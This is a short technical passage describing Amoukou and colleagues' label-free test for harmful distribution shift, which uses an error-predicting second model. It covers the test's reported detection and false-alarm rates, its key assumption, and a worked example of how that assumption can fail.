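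Amoukou and colleagues designed a test for systems that have no labels from deployment. A second model predicts the main model's error on each input, and the test tracks how often that prediction exceeds a threshold. On artificial shifts in four datasets, it detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, only 2% of alarms were false, but the test missed about half of the harmful changes.

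The second model sometimes flags inputs on which the main model does well. The method's guarantee assumes that the share of such inputs does not, on average, rise above its level before deployment. Checking this assumption requires labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in their experiments.

Using a shift detector in place of the second model could badly violate the assumption. In the running example, 9.3% of inputs are flagged but correct before any shift. Suppose 40% of inputs then come from a harmless shift, on which the model is still right 93% of the time. The alarm rate rises to 38%, and the test would give a lower bound of 28.7% on the share of wrong outputs, when the true share is 7%. Labelling 20 flagged inputs would probably show whether the shift was harmful, since the model would get about 19 right after the harmless shift and about 7 after the harmful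 one.
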